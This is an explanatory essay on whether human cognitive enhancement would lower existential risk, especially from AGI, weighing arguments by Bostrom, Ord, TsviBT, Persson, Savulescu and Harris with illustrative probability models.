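# Would Smarter People Reduce Existential Risk? Cognitive Enhancement and Its Critics

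## What is cognitive enhancement, and what does it have to do with existential risk?

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises people's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. In *Smart Policy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) described it as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities, including perception, attention, understanding, memory and reasoning. This definition covers both schooling and gene editing, and Bostrom noted that people have used some of the methods for thousands of years. Some recent writers prefer the term "human intelligence amplification" (HIA), and usually mean large gains by it.

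An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The dispute over cognitive enhancement arises because smarter people seem likely to be better at foreseeing and preventing such a catastrophe, but developing engineered viruses and nuclear weapons also takes intelligence.

Most of the current debate is about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research, which includes alignment, makes them less likely to cause harm. The two can overlap, since a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

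### Intelligence and IQ

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on quite different ones, such as mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern general intelligence, and IQ tests measure it imperfectly. Test makers scale the scores so that the reference population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

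Much of the recent writing on enhancement and AI comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who signs as TsviBT. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT (2026) first defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to solve any problem where thinking is the bottleneck. This includes wisdom, good judgement, political charisma and even empathy, but not kindness or conscientiousness. In practice, he uses "intelligence" to mean IQ, because IQ is easy to measure and traits that are hard to measure are hard to raise. He acknowledges that this could distort things. Arguments can also go wrong here, because the hoped-for benefits often depend on intelligence in the broad sense, while the technology would raise IQ.

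### The routes

The most modest methods of cognitive enhancement address something that impairs the brain, such as lead in the environment or a lack of iodine in the diet. They can greatly help children who would otherwise grow up poisoned or malnourished, but they do little for anyone else. Education builds knowledge and skill, and stimulant drugs can help a tired person concentrate, but neither is likely to raise underlying ability much. It is less clear what brain interfaces could achieve. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT says current implants have fewer than ten thousand connections and guesses that a major effect would take more than a million. He also points out that nobody knows what a computer wired to a brain should compute to help it think.

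Embryo selection means choosing among embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by their predicted traits. The prediction comes from a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Choosing once among a handful of embryos is expected to raise intelligence only slightly. The large estimates are for techniques that repeat the selection many times in cells before there is an embryo, or that edit the genome directly. TsviBT puts the optimistic ceiling for editing the brain cells of adults at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and expects about 50 points from engineering the genome a child starts life with. These are one advocate's estimates for things nobody has done, and he labels the numbers in his summary table as made up.

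### How the debate developed

In the 2000s, enhancement was mainly a subject for bioethics. *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2006) reviewed the methods then available. A later survey, *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009), covered authenticity, the good life, the role of medicine and the difficulties facing regulators. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had by then proposed the reversal test, in which anyone who opposes raising a trait is asked to explain why lowering it would not be better.

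Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, discussed the connection with existential risk at length in 2009, after one of them, writing as Roko, proposed enhancement as a way to reduce such risks. Anders Sandberg suspected that most of the benefit of enhancement would go to other people. If everybody became 1% smarter, nobody would notice much from day to day, but the economy might grow by a few percent and government might improve. This creates a free-rider problem, since each person would prefer that everyone else put up with the side effects. Sandberg wrote that he did not know whether existential risk would fall. Another contributor thought it would rise, because the people most likely to cause an accident with AI or biotechnology are moderately intelligent and well-meaning, and enhancement would create more of them.

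Roko also offered data, mainly correlations between test scores and the quality of government across countries and American states. Critics on the forum replied that good government produces good schools, which produce good scores. They had a point, and correlations of this kind are very weak evidence that higher scores lead to better government.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought enhancement into the discussion of AI strategy. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, gives one reason: an AI is probably easier to control when the gap in ability between it and its controllers is smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AGI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) reports that he sees enhancement as a main way to avoid this, perhaps the main one, provided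 that governments or someone else delay AGI first. Very smart people would then use the delay to solve alignment. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, now has an appeal to biotech researchers, funders and policymakers titled *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*.

The argument revived in November 2025, when TsviBT published his reasons for thinking that amplification lowers the risk from AGI. Two months later he published a longer list of ways it might raise that risk. In March 2026, *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) took the case to the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Some readers there answered that AGI would arrive before any enhanced child grew up. Others objected to reopening any discussion of eugenics, given its history, or warned that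 the inventors of such a technology would have little say in how governments used it. The writer Beren Millidge, quoted in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, thinks that amplified humans would pose a "deeper and more intractable alignment problem" than AI does, because nobody can assume that heavily modified people would keep human values.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a grant round of $2–4 million for human self-enhancement, funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The announcement presented enhanced intelligence as a way for humans to keep pace with AI. TsviBT, who recommended grants in that round, wrote in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) that he was not very interested in projects whose best plausible result was a small gain.

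This literature is thin and lopsided. The same person wrote both the most detailed recent case for amplification and the most detailed list of reasons against it, and he works on bringing it about. He deserves credit for writing the list. But both essays consist of reasoning from premises, one of which is that AGI kills everyone unless somebody has solved alignment first. A reader who thinks that is unlikely should lower their estimates of both the benefit and the harm of amplification.

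### Three proposals under one name

In 2009, Sandberg discussed a small gain in intelligence for everyone. Such a gain would increase the number of very able people by more than the change in the average suggests. Suppose everyone gained 3 IQ points, a fifth of a standard deviation. On a normal curve, the share of people above 130 would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, and the share above 145 would nearly double, from about one in 740 to one in 390. This holds only if people at the top gain as much as everyone else. Removing lead would not have that effect, since most of the benefit goes to the children who were exposed. TsviBT supports removing it anyway, but expects it to add little to humanity's maximum ability.

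Other advocates want a large gain for a few researchers. If Anyone Builds It hopes for alignment researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein", able to see their own blind spots and to get a theory right on the first try. Voters, ministers and company boards would not be enhanced. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on who the researchers are and what they choose to work on. The site answers that humans share basic motives and have some chance of telling who is kind.

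TsviBT defends making large intelligence gains, of 30 or 50 IQ points, available to everyone. That would be enough to make an average person a genius, or a genius one of the greatest in history. In the long term, he wants many people to be seven standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion is that intelligent, so there is most likely nobody at that level among the world's eight billion or so people. No test could establish the corresponding IQ of 205, because nobody can calibrate a test on people that rare. The number is better read as shorthand for a level of intelligence nobody has yet encountered.

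He insists on open access for two reasons. First, he thinks reserving the technology for the virtuous would be unworkable and morally fraught, especially since parents already use polygenic screening to lower their children's risk of disease. Second, open access is a harder test, because if amplification reduces the risk even when reckless people can have it, the case does not depend on anyone's skill at picking recipients. Even with open access, not everyone would be amplified, since a method that works on embryos does nothing for people already alive, and many parents would decline it.

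If we treat the three as one, we may use evidence for one to support another. The case for getting rid of lead is strong whatever one believes about AI, but it provides almost no support for adding 50 IQ points to a healthy child. A few brilliant researchers might solve a technical problem without changing the politics of an international treaty. TsviBT suspects that alignment research gains mostly from extremely smart people, whereas capabilities research also gains from having more people who are only fairly smart. If so, a small gain for everyone could be the worst of the three for AI risk, even though it is by far the least controversial.

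### What the argument needs

To get from "people become smarter" to "existential risk falls", several things have to hold.

- The gain is real. People must become better at hard problems, and higher scores on a test do not guarantee that. TsviBT excludes interventions that merely keep someone awake, lift their mood or raise results on tests that do not carry over.
- It arrives in time. A child enhanced as an embryo needs roughly two decades to become a working researcher, and an AGI built before then would not wait. TsviBT replies that amplification could help sooner than that, by showing people that they need not gamble on AGI to get cures and abundance.
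- It improves judgement as well as problem solving. Someone can be superb at mathematics and still misjudge which project is too dangerous to start.
- Institutions use it. Good analysis prevents nothing if the ministry, company or funder that receives it has reasons to ignore it.
- Protective work gains more than dangerous work. Enhanced people would go into capabilities research as well as safety research, and into weapons laboratories as well as public health. What matters is which side pulls ahead.

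Someone who gave each of these an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all five at about one in three. They are not independent, since better judgement, for instance, would probably lead more people to do protective work. The calculation only shows how quickly confidence in an argument falls as steps are added, even when each step looks likely.

Some ways enhancement could fail are also worse than others. If the gain isn't real or comes too late, the world loses some money and attention, and the attempt may have harmed the people enhanced. If the gain is real and comes in time, but helps dangerous work more than it helps work that reduces risk, enhancement raises the risk it was meant to lower, and a bigger gain makes things worse. *HIA and X-risk part 2* illustrates this danger with a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength, which would be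 disastrous unless the child also acquired an adult's self-control.

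## Why might smarter people lower the risk?

Advocates of enhancement need a reason to expect that extra intelligence would prevent more catastrophes than it caused. Their oldest argument is that smarter people could do much more research. Another is that there is no obvious reason to think today's level of intelligence is the safest one. TsviBT has since added two more, mainly about AGI.

### More research

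In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short piece for the *Nature* podcast, Bostrom (2008) imagined a cheap and completely safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Nobody taking it would notice much. But if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined. Not even Einstein or Darwin at their peak contributed that much in a year. *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), a later version from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the gain would be "at least" that large rather than "roughly the same", and adds that it could be much greater.

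The estimate holds only if a 1% gain in thinking produces a 1% gain in results. We can't use IQ scores to check this because IQ, unlike weight, has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 101 is not 1% smarter than a person with an IQ of 100. We would need to know how much more a scientist discovers with each extra point. If 15 more points meant 20% more output, one more point would mean about 1.2% more, and the estimate would be about right. If ability stopped mattering once someone was clever enough to do research, the gain would be close to zero.

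There is some evidence against such a cutoff. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed American children who had scored in the top 1% on a test of mathematical ability. The top quarter of that group later earned patents and doctorates about twice as often as the bottom quarter. Some of that gap may exist because higher scorers got into better universities, an advantage that a drug given to everyone would not reproduce.

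Research also needs money, equipment and patients for clinical trials, which a drug would not supply. But Bostrom was comparing the drug with 100,000 extra scientists, who would need their own salaries and laboratories, so his estimate may even be too low on this point.

For existential risk, the bigger problem is that he estimated only speed. If every field moved 1% faster, dangerous discoveries would arrive sooner along with the protective ones. In a *Washington Post* interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, he said that smarter people would reach advanced technology sooner, but that their progress might also be less like monkeys hammering at typewriters and more like "the work of insight and purpose". They might then foresee some hazards and avoid them. The case for lower risk depends on this second possibility, and the calculation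 about 10 million scientists provides no evidence for it.

### More people at the top

In the earlier example, a 3-point gain for everyone nearly doubled the share of people with IQs above 145. A 5-point gain would multiply that share by about 2.8. Suppose the average IQ rises from 100 to 105 and the standard deviation stays at 15. Before the gain, a score of 145 is (145 − 100) / 15 = 3 standard deviations above the mean, and on a normal curve 0.135% of people score higher. After the gain, it is (145 − 105) / 15 = 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.38% score higher. In a country of 100 million people, the number above 145 would rise from about 135,000 to about 383,000.

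The factor grows with the threshold:

| IQ above | Share when the mean is 100 | Share when the mean is 105 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 1.6 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| 145 | 0.135% | 0.383% | 2.8 |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 3.9 |

These figures depend on who gains, so we can infer very little about the top of the distribution from the average gain alone. If people at the top gain less than others, so that the standard deviation narrows from 15 to 14, the factor at 145 falls from 2.8 to 1.6. If instead a tenth of parents, chosen at random, give their children 50 extra points and nobody else changes anything, the average for that generation still rises by 5 points, but about 6.4% of its members score above 145, nearly 50 times the original share.

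The factor of 2.8 can also exaggerate the benefit. After a uniform 5-point rise, about two-thirds of the people above 145 would otherwise have scored between 140 and 145. They have become slightly more able, and nothing special happens at 145. If 15 extra points mean 20% more output, giving everyone 5 points raises total output by about 6%. If 15 points double output, the rise is about 26%. Output would rise 2.8-fold only on problems that nobody below 145 could solve.

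TsviBT thinks AGI poses roughly this kind of problem. He thinks getting through its creation safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that the current population cannot solve in the few decades available, so he cares more about the top of the intelligence range than about the average. A commenter on his March 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post objected that the world may be held back more by its failure to carry out ideas it already has, which would make the average more important. He answered that ideas and the ability to carry them out were probably both in short supply.

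How much smarter people would help may depend on the risk. Long before 2020, public health specialists knew that a pandemic was likely and that countries needed better surveillance and larger stockpiles, but governments mostly declined to pay for them. Progress on AI alignment seems more limited by a shortage of ideas, since researchers don't broadly trust any existing method to work on systems much more capable than people.

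### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) gave an argument that does not depend on any estimate of output. In *The Reversal Test*, they suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

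Their test for this bias can be used whenever someone thinks that raising any quantity would have bad consequences overall. The test is to consider whether lowering it would be good. A person who rejects both changes must think that the present value is a local optimum, meaning better than any value close to it. Few values are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. The person therefore needs to explain why it is, and without an explanation, we have reason to suspect bias.

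Sometimes there is a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit to offset the cost of changing them.

They were asking whether the long-term consequences of greater intelligence would be good on balance. TsviBT applies the same reasoning to existential risk alone, in three lines:

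1. Making many people less intelligent would not lower existential risk.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for existential risk.
3. Therefore, raising intelligence would probably lower existential risk.

He calls this a proof and then says that it isn't really one.

The first line is harder to defend than it looks. Most people would hate the idea of making humanity less intelligent, but mainly because it would leave people poorer and sicker, not because it would make extinction more likely. Someone can consistently believe that a less intelligent species would have been safer because it would never have built nuclear weapons, and still think that being less intelligent would have been much worse overall. That person accepts that lower intelligence would reduce the risk, and so passes the test. Bostrom and Ord allow for this kind of answer. They say that the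 philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass a similar test about parental control, because he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now.

One defence of the first line of argument is that nuclear weapons already exist. Making people less intelligent today would not uninvent them, and it would leave less able people in charge of them. This is a good reply for existing dangers, but it doesn't apply to technologies that people have yet to invent.

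Another defence is that greater intelligence could lower the total risk over our whole future, even if it raises the risk for a while. A species that never develops advanced technology can never deflect a large asteroid, so it faces that danger for as long as it lasts. If its risk of extinction is one in a million each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving another million years. A smarter species that faces a single 20% risk while inventing dangerous technology, and is perfectly safe afterwards, has an 80% chance. I made up these numbers to illustrate that the defence depends on counting risk over a very long time.

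 The duller species has the better odds of survival for roughly the first 220,000 years.

### Replies to the reversal test

Critics can also argue that the present level of intelligence might be a good one because other things have adapted to it. Bostrom and Ord consider a biological version of this argument, that evolution has already tuned human intelligence to its best value. They answer that modern life demands far more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did. Bigger brains required more food when food was scarce and made childbirth more dangerous, but both drawbacks now matter less. Evolution may also have missed some possible improvements, and it selects for reproduction, not well-being.

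These are good answers about genes, but people have also built institutions to suit their present abilities. Exams, contracts, safety rules and secrets depend on assumptions about what other people can work out. Similarly, if everybody became perfectly truthful overnight, courts and negotiations that allow for some lying would work badly for a while, even though nobody thinks the present amount of lying is ideal.

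Bostrom and Ord treat such problems as transition costs. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula and governments their tax codes, but they would only have to do it once, and the benefits would be permanent. This argument is persuasive for tax codes but much less so for extinction, because a society that destroys itself during the transition never gets the permanent benefits.

A different reply is that risk need not rise or fall steadily as intelligence increases. People might be most dangerous when they are clever enough to build something lethal but not clever enough to control it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk per century is 10% when the average IQ is 85, 20% at 100, 25% at 115 and 5% at 145. Starting from 100, a 15-point gain would raise the risk and a 45-point gain would greatly reduce it, but a population that improved gradually would have to pass through the most dangerous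 levels first. Someone who believes in a curve like this would reject the first line of the three-line argument, since a slightly less intelligent population would be safer, but could still favour a very large gain.

We can learn little from the reversal test about changes that large. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. They were mostly considering small or moderate gains, and TsviBT's long-term goal is far larger. The next hundred IQ points might not lower the risk even if the first few do.

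Intelligence in a population is also more than one quantity, since the same average gain can produce very different numbers of exceptional people, as the 5-point example showed. Bostrom and Ord found a related difficulty with inequality. For a person at the average level of welfare, either a gain or a loss makes society less equal, so equality really is at a local optimum there. A balance between rivals might also be at a local optimum, if a change on either side upset an arrangement that had kept the peace.

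In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, the philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought, and that the people it challenges can meet the burden of proof in a way its inventors overlooked.

### Fast and slow changes

A rapid rise in intelligence might do harm that a slow one would not, because laws and habits need time to catch up. The twentieth century is a rough test of a slow rise. The political scientist James Flynn found that average IQ scores had risen steeply in 30 countries. Americans gained about 22 points between 1932 and 2002. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* compares this rise with the record of war. The world averaged six international conflicts a year in the 1950s and less than one a year in the new millennium, and organised violence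 killed fewer civilians in 2008 than in any year since counting began in 1989.

This is some evidence against the idea that smarter populations must be more violent, but we can infer little from it about extinction. Those 70 years include the Second World War and the invention of nuclear weapons, which gave people their first means of destroying civilisation within hours. The danger from unused nuclear weapons would not show up in a count of wars. The figures also stop before the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine, and psychologists disagree about how much of the rise in scores was a rise in general intelligence.

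The pace was also slow, at 22 points in 70 years, or about three points a decade. A family that used genome engineering to add 50 points in a single generation would make the same kind of change more than five times as fast.

Bostrom and Ord have a second thought experiment, the double reversal test, which they think takes account of transition costs and the other replies. A chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists develop a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. It would be absurd to poison the water again to stop this. Bostrom and Ord argue that it would therefore also be good to use the therapy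 in a world where nobody had poisoned the water, since the consequences are the same.

This example works well for the modest, gradual gain it describes, but a reader might well want to slow down a large, sudden one. The example also concerns consequences as a whole. Someone could refuse to poison the water because the harm would be certain and widespread, and still believe that a smarter population runs a slightly higher risk of destroying itself.

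Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty is not by itself a reason to leave things alone, because the surprises could be good ones, and greater intelligence might help people stop pandemics or notice threats that nobody yet understands. That is fair, and leaving things alone has risks too. But we still have to ask whether the good effects would outweigh the bad, and the reversal test was attractive because it seemed to avoid that question. The test somewhat challenges anyone who is sure that a small, slow gain would be dangerous, but it isn't enough to justify a large gain.

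### Good outcomes need more ideas

TsviBT argues that the good effects should be larger, because good outcomes are harder to achieve. Most changes to a complicated thing make it worse. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do next. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is much easier than extracting useful energy from it. He thinks the same is true of AI, where causing havoc takes less understanding than building something that benefits humanity. Good outcomes therefore need more ideas than bad ones, and some of the problems allow only one attempt. Since intelligence produces ideas, he concludes that more of it should help good outcomes more than bad ones.

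The examples are convincing, but they support the conclusion only with a further assumption about timing. If good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, the bad ones will tend to become possible first. Suppose a dangerous technology needs 10 new ideas, making it safe needs 30, and researchers working on each produce one a year. The danger arrives in year 10 and the protection in year 30. If both rates double, the danger arrives in year 5 and the protection in year 15, so the dangerous period shrinks from 20 years to 10.

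Whether that helps depends on the danger. If each unprotected year carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one rises from 82% to 90%. If the first use of the technology is fatal, faster thinking only moves the catastrophe from year 10 to year 5. Nuclear weapons pose a yearly risk, and people already have the ideas needed to build them, so extra ideas can go towards avoiding their use. TsviBT believes the first use of AGI would be fatal. His argument therefore works for AGI only if something holds back the dangerous research or the extra ideas go mostly to safety. He accepts the first condition and calls a pause or slowdown the top priority.

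TsviBT also has a general answer to the worry that extra intelligence would be put to bad uses. If society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, he replies, that is itself a serious, hard problem, which more brainpower might help to solve. He says the same to those who think humanity needs wisdom or better values more than IQ, since judgement is a difficult mental task and even values depend on understanding.

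This argument has some merit. But the difficulty of a problem shows only that intelligence would be useful for solving it, not that the people who gain intelligence would work on it or finish before the harm was done. If every failure of intelligence counts as a reason for more intelligence, it would also be very hard for any evidence to count against the argument. He then doubts that some critics are sincere, because anyone who really believed that society turns cleverness into harm ought to be working to fix that. Perhaps they ought to, but their criticism could be right even if they are too lazy or busy to do so.

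### Would abundance make people want AGI less?

TsviBT's other argument is that smarter people would weaken the motive for building AGI. People who want to build it mostly justify it by its expected benefits, such as cures for disease, longer lives, and cheap energy and housing. If millions of very able people were already providing these things, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and its developers would find it harder to defend their work in public. He adds that richer societies have more resources for monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties, and that their members are freer to care about the long term. As evidence, he cites the centuries-long trend towards better health, more leisure, less war and more liberty, which may result from industrial wealth.

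The trend is real, but the same wealth paid for nuclear arsenals and now pays for AI. AI developers need enormous amounts of capital and computing power, which only a rich economy can supply. Abundance may well reduce the need for AGI while making it easier to afford, and we can't tell from the historical trend which effect is stronger.

A commenter in the March 2026 discussion of TsviBT's post attacked the claim about motives more directly. The commenter wrote that developers are building AGI because they think they can, not because they fear a shortage of people with high IQs, and that they expect it to be cheaper than people, easier to control, better at solving problems than the smartest possible human, and available much sooner. If that is right, a supply of brilliant scientists would not remove the motive, because enhanced people would still need sleep and salaries, and nobody could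 copy them.

TsviBT replied that he was not confident either way, and he narrowed the claim. A single company asked to stop can always answer that somebody else will build AGI anyway, and abundance would not change that. But when people propose a strong global ban, opponents say that humanity lacks the brainpower to cure cancer or ageing by itself and should not give up the technology that could. He wants to be able to answer that people can get those cures on a reasonable timescale without the risk.

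This argument is more plausible than the original one, but narrower. Enhancement would remove one objection to a ban, and only among people who believed that enhanced scientists would deliver the cures, but it would not stop anybody from wanting AGI. Another commenter, Riccardo Zucco, doubted that society would give up AGI if AGI was likely to come first, even after a demonstration that society could manage without it. TsviBT said he was also quite uncertain about this, and wanted somebody to find out why people are really pursuing AGI and what would lead the researchers to stop.

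## Would it also help people who want to do harm?

If cognitive enhancement were open to everyone, it would also be open to people who would like to kill millions. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this is a reason to oppose it. Their critic John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their own summary, which has five steps:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
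2. Scientific progress increasingly allows small groups, or even individuals, to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
3. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can bring about such a large moral improvement now, and probably nobody will be able to soon.
5. Until somebody can, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still.

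Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement, which Douglas (2008) defined in *Moral Enhancement* as an intervention likely to leave a person with morally better motives than before. They would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, with drugs or genetic changes if necessary.

The 2008 argument, qualified by the words "in one respect", gives a reason against cognitive enhancement, but Persson and Savulescu said they had not weighed that reason against the benefits. They later went further in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, saying that technological progress became bad overall about half a century ago, when it gave people the means to end all worthwhile life. They say it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

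### How much a small minority matters

Suppose 10,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1% a year. With 30,000 such people, it is about 3%. Over a century, the risk would be 63% with 10,000 people and 95% with 30,000.

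The one-in-a-million figure is invented, because nobody knows the real numbers. But the model shows why Persson and Savulescu worry about a minority too small for any survey to detect. As long as the yearly risk is low, it grows in proportion to the number of capable people, however decent most of them are.

If only people with IQs above 145 were capable of doing such harm, a 5-point gain for everyone would multiply the number of capable people by 2.8. But if scientists simplified a method so that anyone above 130 could use it, the number would rise 17-fold without anybody becoming smarter. Persson and Savulescu, quoted by the Oxford Martin School, say that education and ordinary science may soon bring us to the point where one person could end all life. If so, refusing enhancement would delay the danger but not prevent it.

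Intelligence is also only one thing an attacker needs. Most serious plots require money, materials and practical experience, and often helpers, any of whom may reveal the plan.

### Is harm really easier than help?

Persson and Savulescu illustrate the first step with the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris calls this absurd. Someone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save everyone in it, and in 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. Harris adds that a government can vote in a few minutes to buy vaccines, and that the eradication of smallpox still saves lives every year.

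Persson and Savulescu reply that their claim was about how often people get the opportunity to harm or to help. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many, because other people must first be in danger and the driver must be in a position to help. Getting rid of smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country. Spreading a disease also takes less medical knowledge than inventing a vaccine.

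They add that destroying the world ends the future permanently, while stopping someone from destroying it protects the future only until the next attempt. Harris writes that there is "no such thing as *ensuring* safety", and they take this as conceding their point.

They have the stronger argument about extinction, but it doesn't need the general claim about harm and help. The danger depends on how many attempts succeed, which varies from one weapon to another. A good vaccine can make one disease nearly useless to an attacker, but there is no comparable defence against a nuclear explosion, and attackers can choose the weapon with the weakest defence.

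### What defenders would have to achieve

The one-in-a-million figure already includes the effect of today's defenders, such as police officers, vaccine researchers and colleagues who report something suspicious. If the number of capable people triples, the share of plots that succeed must fall by two-thirds to keep the yearly risk at 1%.

Enhancement would produce more able defenders too, and they might manage this. Suppose that many teams each have the same independent chance of stopping any plot, and that the number of teams triples along with the number of potential attackers. If half of all plots get past today's teams, only 0.5³, or 12.5%, would get past three times as many. There would be three times as many plots, each a quarter as likely to succeed, so the risk would fall from 1% to 0.75%. The result depends heavily on how good the defence is to begin with:

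| Plots stopped now | Plots stopped by three times as many teams | Yearly risk afterwards (1% now) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 66% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 0.75% |
| 80% | 99% | 0.12% |

The two effects cancel out if defenders already stop about 42% of plots. If the number of teams grows by only half while the number of potential attackers triples, defenders must already be stopping 89% of plots for the effects to cancel out.

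These figures overstate how well defenders would do, because real teams tend to miss the same plots for the same reasons. A person who works alone and tells nobody leaves few clues, however many people are looking. On the other hand, defenders can work openly, with public money, legal backing and the support of nearly everybody. They could also reduce the danger before there is any plot, for example by controlling access to dangerous materials. So enhancement need not favour attackers. Defenders already outnumber them by a huge margin, but they also have to be good at stopping the particular kind of attack that enhancement makes easier.

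### Would smarter people want to do less harm?

Tripling the number of capable people would also leave the risk unchanged if each of them became a third as likely to attack. Harris gives some reason to hope for this, because he thinks morality depends largely on reasoning. He argues that racial hatred, unlike a gut reaction such as a fear of spiders, usually depends on false beliefs about other people, which education and clearer thinking can correct. He credits education, law and public disapproval with a dramatic fall in racism over the past hundred years.

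Persson and Savulescu agree that reasoning helps, but point out that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They also suspect that much apparent tolerance is a façade, and cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, the philosopher Vojin Rakić sides with them, saying that Harris may give too little attention to the gap between what people believe is right and what they do.

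The long decline in murder is more encouraging. Persson and Savulescu claimed that moral teaching has improved people far more slowly than education has increased their knowledge. The Oxford Martin School article responds that England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times, a 40-fold drop, while Western incomes rose nearly 60-fold. Better policing and stronger government may explain much of this decline, but it shows that societies can become far less violent without moral drugs. It is weaker evidence about the rare person who wants to kill millions, whose motives may have little in common with those of someone who kills in a tavern fight. And as Persson and Savulescu say, a single outbreak of violence could now be enough to cause a catastrophe.

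Some people with destructive aims have been very well educated. A 2018 Slate essay on enhancement cites Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a Harvard-educated mathematician whose writing about the dangers of technology influenced a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. According to the essay, people like him do not necessarily lack intelligence, abstract reasoning or true beliefs. Learning more about environmental destruction might even strengthen the motives of someone who already thought the planet would be better off without people.

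The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is a more worrying case because it was an organisation. It recruited graduates in science, medicine and engineering, some from leading universities, and put them to work on chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Their education did not stop them from taking part, and many of their colleagues went along with them.

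Aum also failed at much of what it tried. It had money, trained staff and several years, but its biological attacks came to nothing and it killed far fewer people than it had hoped to. This shows that a few degrees and a wish to kill are not enough, which is reassuring for now. But a lack of skill probably contributed to the failures, and enhancement would provide more of it. Secrecy and an erratic leader probably hurt the work as well, and a higher IQ would not necessarily have fixed either problem. We also can't infer from one notorious group how common such people are. To know whether ability makes people more or less likely to join, we would have to compare Aum's recruits with the great majority of science graduates who never joined anything like it.

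The same case raises a problem for moral enhancement. Aum's leader taught that killing people could benefit them spiritually. A follower who believed this might have become more dangerous if a drug had made him more eager to help others. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris says his dispute with Persson and Savulescu has come to involve the difference between making people behave better and merely making them more motivated to be moral. Stronger moral motives are an improvement only in people whose beliefs about right and wrong are roughly correct, which supports Harris's view that moral improvement needs good reasoning.

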